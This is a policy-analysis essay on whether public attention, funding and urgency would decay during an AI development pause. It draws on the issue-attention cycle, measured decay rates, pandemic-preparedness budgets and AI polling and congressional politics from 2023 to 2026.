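# Keeping Attention, Funding and Urgency Alive During an AI Pause

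## What a pause is for and what can decay while it lasts

A moratorium is a rule or agreement that stops an activity for a time, usually until people know, build or decide something. An AI pause is a moratorium on training or developing AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. Most proposed pauses are aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which its makers might be unable to control. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had broad scientific consensus and strong public support, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, publicly supported slower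 development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. As of early December 2026, no government has imposed a pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), so the evidence on how one would go has to come from moratoria on other technologies, AI politics since 2023 and modeling.

The usual argument for a pause is that it gives people time to do safety research, develop testing methods and verification tools, write laws and train staff. A pause provides only the time, so its value depends on how people use that time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attached that condition to his own call for a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

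How much research can be done during a pause depends on who does it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, wrote one of the main pause proposals. Kokotajlo doubted that humans alone could solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system share its makers' values, even in a decade. He thought a few years could plausibly be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed.

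Effort can also fall during a pause. Suppose everyone works at full rate for the first two years of a ten-year pause and at a fifth of that rate for the other eight. The total is 2 + (8 × 0.2) = 3.6 years of full-rate work, less than a four-year pause would yield if effort never fell. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a longer pause isn't necessarily better. Decay, the fall in attention, funding or urgency after a pause begins, can cancel most of the benefit of the added years.

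Other things may grow during a pause. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems, accumulates if a pause stops training but not building, and know-how may accumulate with it. This stock, called an overhang, allows AI capabilities to jump quickly when the pause ends or someone breaks it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that after a broken agreement developers might race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. A wasted pause can therefore be worse than no pause, because the old problems remain and there is less time to react to them.

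Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, would do much of the government's share of the preparation. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In mid-2026 a frontier developer proposed strengthening it so that it could become the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses this plan.

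### Attention, funding and urgency

Attention, funding and urgency sit with different people, which is the main reason to expect them to fall at different speeds.

Attention here means the attention of the public and the press. Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public interest in a problem rises suddenly and then fades while the problem remains. A pause might speed up the fading, because it stops the release of startling new models and the accidents that come with them. Legislators also respond to such events, which a pause is meant to prevent. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress in September 2026, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc).

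Funding follows the budget calendar. A legislature that votes money in a year of alarm goes on paying salaries after the headlines have gone, and a five-year grant lasts through several news cycles. But a finance committee can also trim a testing programme while most voters are still worried about AI, since few of them will notice the cut.

Urgency is the sense among decision-makers that work must be finished soon, and it can be missing even when attention is at its height. On 15 September 2026, days after the industry's warnings, lawmakers quickly voiced concern. But the Republican senators' policy lunch that day did not discuss AI regulation in any depth, and no bill had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

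Urgency can also arise inside an organisation without a public event. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he reported that it let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a company's description of its own conduct, and the restart date was only weeks away. The case shows that a halt can produce preparation quickly when the same managers control the halt, the staff and the money. A national pause would divide those powers among a legislature, several agencies and private firms, all of which would have to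 keep working for years.

Declines in attention, funding and urgency need different remedies. A protected budget keeps testers employed but doesn't give anyone a reason to hurry. A deadline may keep officials working after the public has lost interest, but the laboratory would still need funding.

### Four outcomes

Whether a moratorium holds and whether preparation advances are separate matters, and together they give four outcomes.

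| | Preparation advances | Preparation stalls |
|---|---|---|
| The moratorium holds | Development restarts with tests, laws and trained staff in place | Everyone obeys the rule, and the planned restart arrives with the original problems unsolved |
| The moratorium lapses | Development restarts early, with some of the tools ready | Development restarts early, with little ready and perhaps an overhang |

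Defenders of a pause usually have the top left cell in mind, and critics the bottom right. The top right, where a pause fails while it is still in force, deserves more attention than it gets. This failure is hard to see because preparation, unlike compliance, leaves few physical traces. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors locate AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what the chips are running. Such measures can show that a halt is holding, but they don't measure progress in alignment research. A government that relied on them could report full compliance every year and reach the end of the pause without having made any progress. It would then have to restart unprepared or ask for more time, with no particular reason to think it would use the extra years better.

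Time does not improve readiness by itself either. Replying to a reader under the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo listed ways the world might be better prepared to build superintelligence after a delay of a few decades, such as clearer public thinking and widespread lie detectors for AI. But he said it might also be worse prepared in some ways, for instance if people with enhanced intelligence used it to race faster.

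A pause that lapses early with preparation under way is a partial success, because evaluators keep their training and tested verification devices still work. How much this case matters depends on how long one expects pauses to last. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the AI Futures Project's plan, the project expects a complete and permanent pause to collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, possibly in worse geopolitical conditions. If the project is right, such a pause yields only the work people finish before it collapses, so its designers should put the most useful work first.

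### What the current proposals would stop, and for how long

The longest proposed halt is in the draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. It sets an exit condition instead of an end date. The halt would last until people have developed and put in place proper mitigations for the risks, which the drafters think could take decades. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet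 exist. They suggest that an American pause without China might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a US-China pause without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is often called a pause, though most of it is a managed slowdown. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced the plan in July, write that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Research continues in the open until about 2035, by which time AI systems outperform top human experts. The parties then halt until 2040. The time is meant for solving alignment, spreading the technology's benefits and preventing a few people from gaining control of it. Rodriguez and Cox note in their summary that the halt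 may continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. They also report the planners' own estimate that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening.

A deal running from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive five congressional elections and two presidential ones before its final year. In the decade Kokotajlo and his co-writers imagine, the economy grows by around 85% in a year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. People would still think about AI, but with incomes and status to argue over, they might well stop thinking about alignment. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of the late 2030s to look little like today's, so the coalition that signed the deal might no longer exist when the halt began.

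At the other end of the scale, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his five proposed principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. This moratorium on one use of one model is meant to keep the loop slow enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses as wholly inadequate.

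Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September Amodei had written of the good that "an extra year or two" could do, and 126 days is about a third of one year. The figure comes from one model of AI progress and covers only one of his five principles, another of which is pacing the frontier more generally. Decay is hardly a problem with a wait of this length, because two or three months fit inside one budget year and one spell of public alarm, but it is doubtful whether anyone can do much preparation in that time.

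The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) letter sets no length for a pause because its signatories do not ask for one. They are employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories when the letter appeared on 28 July, and the number later reached 1,171. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In their view, a way to "buy time" could become necessary, so that people can deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise the technology better. This reverses the treaty's order, because part of the preparation would come before any halt. That work therefore depends on present alarm and avoids the lull that a pause might bring, but the request does not oblige anyone to use the tools.

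Data-centre moratoria come from a different dispute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill to halt construction of new centres. Deto's *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers* (2026) reports that Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania backed a pause in October 2026, saying communities need safeguards as the industry expands. In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, after a midterm campaign in which the centres' effect on energy costs and the environment had been a major issue, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A halt to construction would limit the overhang, unlike a halt to training alone, but companies could keep training new models in existing centres. And if the preparation consisted only of safeguards on power bills and pollution, a government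 could complete it without doing anything about alignment. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, suggests that voters ask any politician who proposes a data-centre ban where all of this is supposed to end up.

### What Congress has done

Congress has enacted no pause. In September Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge over China. He added that companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. President Trump called the whole issue a "hoax".

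Members of Congress have still introduced many AI bills, though Stanciuc found senators of both parties who expected none of them to advance. Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence outright. Roll Call describes several milder ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. This testing would be preparation in the full sense, but their bill would not impose a pause.

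While AI regulation stalled in Congress, the House was preparing in mid-September to vote on a measure to shield residents from data-centre electricity costs, according to St. George (2026), *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. A "relatively toothless" measure on such costs was the only plausible action before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

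The elections somewhat changed the prospects for a pause bill. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026), and on 6 December Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China. According to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), she also wants a joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Such a committee would give a few members of Congress a standing duty to follow the subject after their colleagues had moved on. A pause bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

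## Estimating how fast public attention will fall

The usual starting point is an essay on whether Americans would go on caring about pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic problems reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom more than any change in real conditions. This issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. Conditions are already bad and some experts worry, but the public has hardly noticed.
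2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel euphoric confidence that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, in money and in sacrifices by large groups, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some push away thoughts that feel threatening, some get bored, and a newer issue is usually entering its own period of alarm.
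5. The issue settles into a long limbo of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

A government would probably enact an AI pause while the public was alarmed, since Congress, as Senator Warner remarked, waits for a scare before acting. The pause would give voters who wanted effective action what they asked for, and most of the preparation would then take place while people were noticing the costs and losing interest. If Downs was right, public interest normally fades this way, and a pause that depends on steady public pressure is poorly designed.

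### Does AI meet Downs's conditions?

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, generally those that affect few people directly, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and either were never exciting or no longer are.

The few people Downs had in mind were a minority, usually less than 15% of the population. How well AI fits depends on the harm in question. Nobody has yet suffered from losing control of a superintelligence, so no direct experience keeps people's attention on that danger. For job loss, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Fearing for a job isn't the same as losing it, and workers are only part of the population, but the worry is common enough to weaken the comparison with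 Downs's minorities. The worry would probably continue during a pause on training, because employers could keep using the models they already had.

The condition about benefits clearly fits the developers and their investors, who are a powerful minority. It fits the majority less well than it did in Downs's example of cars, whose owners put up with smog because they wanted to drive. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. People can benefit from AI without being excited about it, but a pause would leave current products in use, and few voters would miss a model that nobody had released. The public might therefore be slower to resent a pause than restrictions on cars.

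A pause would largely meet the condition about excitement, because startling new models would stop appearing. Downs noted that public interest in the causes of the 1960s riots dropped sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. But existing systems could still fail or help criminals, and a serious breach of the pause would make headlines.

The cycle may not describe some kinds of problem at all. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) argued that wars, energy crises and similar outside events do not fade as Downs described, since nobody could have expected the public to get bored of the Second World War. If Americans believed during a pause that a rival was secretly training larger models, the pause might resemble a war or an energy crisis more than it resembled pollution.

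Together, the conditions suggest that interest in loss of control would fade fairly quickly after a pause began, and that interest in jobs would fade more slowly.

### What remains after the peak

However, Downs argued that the new institutions, programmes and policies governments create while interest is high "almost always persist" after the public has moved on, which matters a good deal for preparation. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress created for the War on Poverty. It was still running in 1972, though with far too little money to reduce poverty decisively. Another agency replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished that one in 1981.

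Peters and Hogwood looked for the same pattern across the whole federal government. They counted 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, where they could compare the years on both sides, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that activity falls from its peak but stays above its old level.

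The 66% figure should be treated with some care because the decades differ in length. The "1930s" in the data start in March 1933, and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which tends to inflate the later figures. Dividing Peters and Hogwood's counts by the years they cover gives more mixed results. Changes to welfare organisations doubled, from about one a year before the 1960s to two a year afterwards, but changes in transportation fell from 2.2 a year to 1.8. Housing peaked in the 1940s and fell from 2.3 changes a year to 1.5. Peters and Hogwood left it out of their list of areas with higher activity after the peak.

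Even a firm 66% would be a poor measure of how much work gets done. In this data, closing an agency or merging two counts as activity. Many of the later changes were replacements. In commerce, for instance, they made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood avoided using budgets to measure political attention because spending can change without any political decision, for example when more people become entitled to a benefit. Their figures can't show whether an AI safety institute would keep its money or run good tests.

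The study is more useful on timing. Peters and Hogwood compared peaks in organisational activity with answers to a question Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s, about the most important problem facing the country. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the decade after in four, and earlier only in welfare. Decades are a coarse unit for judging a pause of a few years, but the pattern suggests that governments do most of their organisational work while the public is alarmed or some time afterwards, and seldom before.

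### Measured rates of decay

The fastest declines appear in online behaviour. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They fitted this curve:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

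Here S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of views at the peak, and C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of two groups of readers. The first term represents readers with a passing interest, whose views fall exponentially. The second represents readers with a lasting interest, whose views fall much more slowly.

The typical β was about 0.4 a day, so the passing interest halves in less than two days. The lasting interest becomes the larger part after 10 or 11 days, and this timing was nearly the same for all five kinds of event. After that, with α at about 0.3, the remaining interest halves only when the time since the peak grows tenfold. It halves between day 10 and day 100, and would halve again by day 1,000 if the curve held beyond the 300 days of data.

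The slow part of the decline varied by event. Views of earthquake articles kept falling for longest (α = 0.48), while views of articles on deaths soon levelled off (α = 0.22), perhaps because the remaining readers were mostly random visitors. Igarashi and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a similar pattern of fast, then slow decline over years in citations of papers and patents and in online attention to songs, films and biographies.

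Insurance purchases are a better guide than page views to whether people will keep supporting a policy, because insurance costs money and a page view is free. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) examines flood insurance purchases in American communities after large floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy the insurance, and a flood hardly changes the price, which the federal government sets by zone. A jump in purchases therefore mostly reflects a change in what people expect.

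The number of flood insurance policies per person was 8% higher in the year of a flood, and 9% higher in the following year, than in the year before the flood. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. If the decline was roughly linear, half of the effect was gone four or five years after the peak. Political attention to alignment probably falls faster, because voters get no yearly reminder like the renewal notices that insurers send.

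Gallagher also found that communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with flooded ones bought more insurance. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. Local news in those markets carried three times as many flood stories when a flood struck. By analogy, an AI accident in another country could revive some interest during a pause, though less than one at home.

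Planners can use the rate of decline to estimate how much of a surge in attention will remain. If the surge halves every h years, the share left after t years is 2^(−t/h).

| Years since the peak | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |

After five years, 3% of the surge is left if h is 1, and 31% if h is 3. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the halt comes about six years after the deal, and the quieter period would start then. By that point, less than 2% of the surge would remain if h is 1, and a quarter if h is 3, unless new models had renewed public interest in the meantime.

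The formula applies only to the surge, and the level attention returns to can matter as much as how fast it falls. Suppose that 2% of people name AI as the country's main problem before an accident and 12% just after it. With an h of 1, 2.3% will name it five years later. But if the episode has permanently raised the normal level to 4%, as Downs would expect, the figure will be 4.3%, nearly twice as high. Developments such as new institutions and reporters with a permanent AI beat might raise the normal level.

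None of these rates was measured on attention to AI. A half-life of one to three years is a reasonable planning range for attention after a pause begins, which is a slower decline than that of interest on Wikipedia and a faster one than that of flood insurance. If attention falls at two speeds rather than with a constant half-life, a designer should expect a steep loss within weeks, then a slow decline that leaves more attention than the table shows.

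### Why interest fades

Downs blamed discouragement, suppressed fear and boredom, but he relied on his own impressions and measured none of them. Psychologists commonly offer two other explanations: that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat pushes out an old one, and that taking one action makes people feel they have settled the matter, so they neglect the other things they ought to do. A pause seems especially likely to make people feel that the matter is settled.

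The pollution debate, which Downs was writing about, is a test of both. In the late 1970s, Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls. The share of Americans who put air and water pollution among the three national problems that most deserved the government's attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970, just after the first Earth Day. Congress then passed strong environmental laws and the country spent billions on pollution control, while the energy crisis, stagflation and unemployment gave people other things to worry about.

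Americans became more worried about pollution, which suggests that neither explanation holds for concern in general. The share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and for water pollution it rose from 40% to 67%, even though almost six in ten believed the country was making progress. In 1977, 47% thought the government was spending too little on the environment and only 11% thought it was spending too much.

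Pollution did largely disappear from the answers when pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems in their own words. People apparently still had room to worry about it, but it no longer came to mind as readily. Resources for the Future suggested that answers to such open questions tend to follow the news, and environmental stories had not been very prominent since 1972. National percentages can't show how any one person's thinking changed, and support for higher environmental spending had slipped a little by the time of the review. Still, the polls are hard to reconcile with the idea that a new law makes the public stop caring.

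Flood insurance gives a similar result. Gallagher found little sign that people drop their policies because their town's new defences make the danger seem dealt with. The same jump and decline followed when another flood hit the same community, and most large flood-control projects were complete before 1980.

The pattern fitted about equally well with homeowners forgetting past floods and with their judging the risk by how easily a flood comes to mind. Gallagher also considered whether newcomers had replaced residents who remembered the flood. The extra insurance soon fell away in communities with growing populations but stayed fairly high in shrinking ones. However, counties with high and low rates of people moving in did not differ significantly, so the evidence on turnover is mixed. Turnover would matter during a long pause, because many of the legislators and officials in charge at the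 end would not have been in office during the scare that caused it.

### AI since the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, so the years since show what happens to public attention while new models keep arriving. Attention would probably be harder to sustain during a pause.

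Americans' concern about AI has not faded since 2023. In Pew Research Center's yearly surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. If the 14-point rise had halved every three years, the share would have fallen to 45% by 2026. If it had halved every year, the share would have fallen to 40%. The rise can't be attributed to the letter, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months before the letter and millions of people were trying it.

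Other polls show larger changes in opinion. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten adults believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, so concern can fall without an AI pause and then rise again.

Question wording also affects the numbers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but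 concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Salience, meaning how readily the issue comes to mind, is much lower. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, no more than 1% of Americans gave an answer in the category for the advancement of computers and technology in any month from April to September 2026. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). The economy came first with 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

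The warnings from AI companies in September did not make AI a top concern for voters either. Just before the November elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were still well ahead of AI. In a separate poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Data centres are built in particular places and may raise household power bills, and this local opposition helps explain how they could become a campaign issue in a year when hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem.

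Congressional staff have noticed that AI is a low priority for voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% put AI or data centres among their top three, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Neither party has a reputation to defend on AI, since 51% of adults told Daniller and colleagues that they agreed with neither party on it. Both parties therefore have little reason to keep raising the subject during a quiet year.

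The open-ended questions probably understate interest in AI. Peters and Hogwood warned that the economy and foreign affairs can crowd lesser issues out of the Gallup answers even when the public cares about those issues. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may also answer "unemployment". But even if the true figure for AI were ten times higher, it would still be below the figure for the economy.

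By the Gallup measure, AI has not yet had a surge of attention that a pause could cause to fade. As with pollution in the mid-1970s, many people are concerned about AI but few would raise it unprompted. Pollution, however, had already been through a peak of attention that produced laws and agencies. An accident serious enough to bring about a pause would presumably create such a peak for AI, and attention would then fall at the rates given above. A pause that leaders negotiated without a public scare would get little public attention from the start, and its designers would have to assume that voters would never press hard for preparation.

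### Indicators to watch

Concern, salience and news coverage can move separately, so a government or campaign group that wants to detect decay should follow each of them. These are the readings for 2026 against which to compare later ones:

| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (June) | Pew Research Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% (October) | Scripps News, from AP-NORC |
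| Workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete | 27% (September) | Saad |
| Technology named as the country's most important problem | 1% or less (April to September) | Gallup |
| Congressional staff who put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues | 6% (spring) | Punchbowl News |

News coverage is likely to fall first. A monthly count of AI stories in a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasts would show the fall, and daily Wikipedia views of articles on AI risk would be an easy way to check it. The count should separate stories about loss of control from stories about jobs, power bills and share prices. Otherwise, coverage of a dispute over data centres could keep the total high even after stories about loss of control, the problem the pause was meant to address, had disappeared.

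The Gallup question is useful for spotting a surge, but its present level is so low that it can hardly fall further. The staff survey may be the best guide to pressure on Congress, since it records what legislators' advisers believe about voters. Concern should fall last. If the share of worried Americans is still near 52% two years into a pause, that would be weak evidence that anyone is still pressing for the work, and officials shouldn't cite it as proof that the public is paying attention. A fall to 40% would be more serious, because it would mean that the pause was losing public consent as well as attention.

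## Estimating what happens to preparation budgets

Agencies tend to last longer than the alarm that led to their creation, as Downs argued, but an agency can survive with too little money to do its job. The best-documented case is American spending on readiness for epidemics and bioterrorism. Congress sharply increased this spending after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and the country has since faced Ebola, Zika and Covid.

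### Pandemic preparedness since 2001

Much of the routine work depends on two federal grant programmes. One funds 62 health departments in the 50 states, four large localities, and eight territories and associated states. The advocacy group Trust for America's Health (2026) says this money supports work including laboratory testing, disease surveillance and incident management. The other grant programme helps hospitals prepare. Both programmes shrank after their early peaks, according to figures HSToday reported for 2016 and the HHS fact sheet *FY2013 PHEP Funding*. The decline is steeper after adjusting for consumer prices.

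| Fiscal year | Public-health grants | In 2023 prices | Hospital grants | In 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (2002 and 2004) | $940m | $1,590m | $515m | $830m |
| 2013 | $584m | $760m | $332m | $430m |
| 2016 | $651m | $830m | $255m | $320m |
| 2023 | $735m | $735m | $305m | $305m |

By 2016 the public-health grants had lost 48% of their real value and the hospital grants 61%. Covid did not restore them, and both were worth less in 2023 than in 2016.

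Congress did spend heavily on each outbreak, but through one-off emergency laws. In December 2014 it approved about $5.4 billion for Ebola. In 2016, while Congress took months to agree on new money for Zika, the Obama administration drew on money meant for preparation, moving about $510 million from the Ebola funds and $44 million from the public-health grants to the new outbreak.

Governments spend freely during an outbreak and then neglect preparedness until the next one, a pattern usually called "panic and neglect". *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a 2017 report by a working group convened by the World Bank, proposed as its main remedy that each country estimate the cost of its preparedness plan and pay for it from its regular budget, as it would for any other standing service.

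Covid added to the regular budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which awards the public-health grants. The agency's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly flat since, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2026 figure is $9.227 billion. Consumer prices rose by about 6% between 2023 and 2025 alone, so the budget has been falling again in real terms. For 2027 the Trump administration requested $5.485 billion, 41% less, although part of that cut would come from moving programmes to other agencies.

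President Biden's requests for CDC preparedness money shrank as the emergency receded. In 2022 the administration proposed $28 billion in mandatory funding for the agency, meaning money outside the yearly spending bills (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A year later it proposed $6.1 billion, more than three-quarters less, as part of a $20 billion package described in the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2023). Congress enacted neither proposal.

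Money that had entered the regular budget declined much more slowly. If the grants fell at a constant rate from their peaks to 2016, their half-life was about 15 years for the public-health grants and nine for the hospital grants, compared with the one to three years suggested above for attention. Over a ten-year pause, a programme that started fully funded and whose budget lost value at those rates would receive 70–80% of the money it needed in total. This is probably optimistic for an AI safety institute, because the health grants go to every state, so every senator has constituents who would notice a cut.

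### The law that expired in 2023

The legal framework did worse than the grants. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 covers, among other things, the national stockpile, the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and disaster medical teams (Murphy, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, 2026). Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, both times with changes prompted by recent emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2025).

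In January 2023, members of the responsible committees considered the next renewal must-pass legislation, Axios (2023) reported. Many provisions expired that September without a renewal. By November, Covid politics had held up the bill, according to Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023). The Center for Health Security (2025) recounts that Congress later extended a few of the powers until September 2025, but a fuller renewal stalled. The law was still lapsed in March 2026, Reiling (2026) wrote on its twentieth anniversary.

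The programmes continued after their authorization expired, because Congress can still fund them without it. But the country lost the revision that would have come with renewal. Apart from some measures in a 2022 spending law, its pandemic programmes still run on rules that Congress last overhauled in June 2019, six months before Covid appeared. Premier, a company that buys supplies for hospitals, argues that the country is less prepared while the law remains lapsed. Premier has a commercial interest in the subject, but the lapse seems unlikely to have helped.

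The parties had come to disagree about the pandemic itself, so Covid seems to have made renewal harder when it should have made it easier. An AI accident could have the same effect. If Republicans and Democrats blamed different people for it, Congress might be unable to agree to renew the institutions that the accident had shown to be necessary.

### AI safety institutes from 2023 to 2025

The AI institutes are newer, and their tasks have changed more than their budgets. Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). The United States launched an institute that November, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. Japan, Canada, South Korea and others announced plans for similar bodies.

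Governments then began to talk about AI differently. The summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 had focused on safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments and companies announced huge investments, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The Group of Seven's statement on AI that June did not include the word "safety".

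Soon after Paris, the British body became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus concedes that this may have been mostly rebranding. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later, and its new duties included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The American change is larger because an agency that is supposed to find dangers in American models now also has to defend their makers abroad.

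Kraus attributes much of the retreat to the Trump administration, but attitudes had begun to change before the 2024 election. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French developer Mistral. Competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing usefulness of AI also pushed governments to retreat.

In Pew's surveys, Americans were about as concerned about AI in 2025 as in 2023, so waning public interest did not cause the retreat. A mandate can change while public concern holds steady, and officials who watched only the polls during a pause would miss the change.

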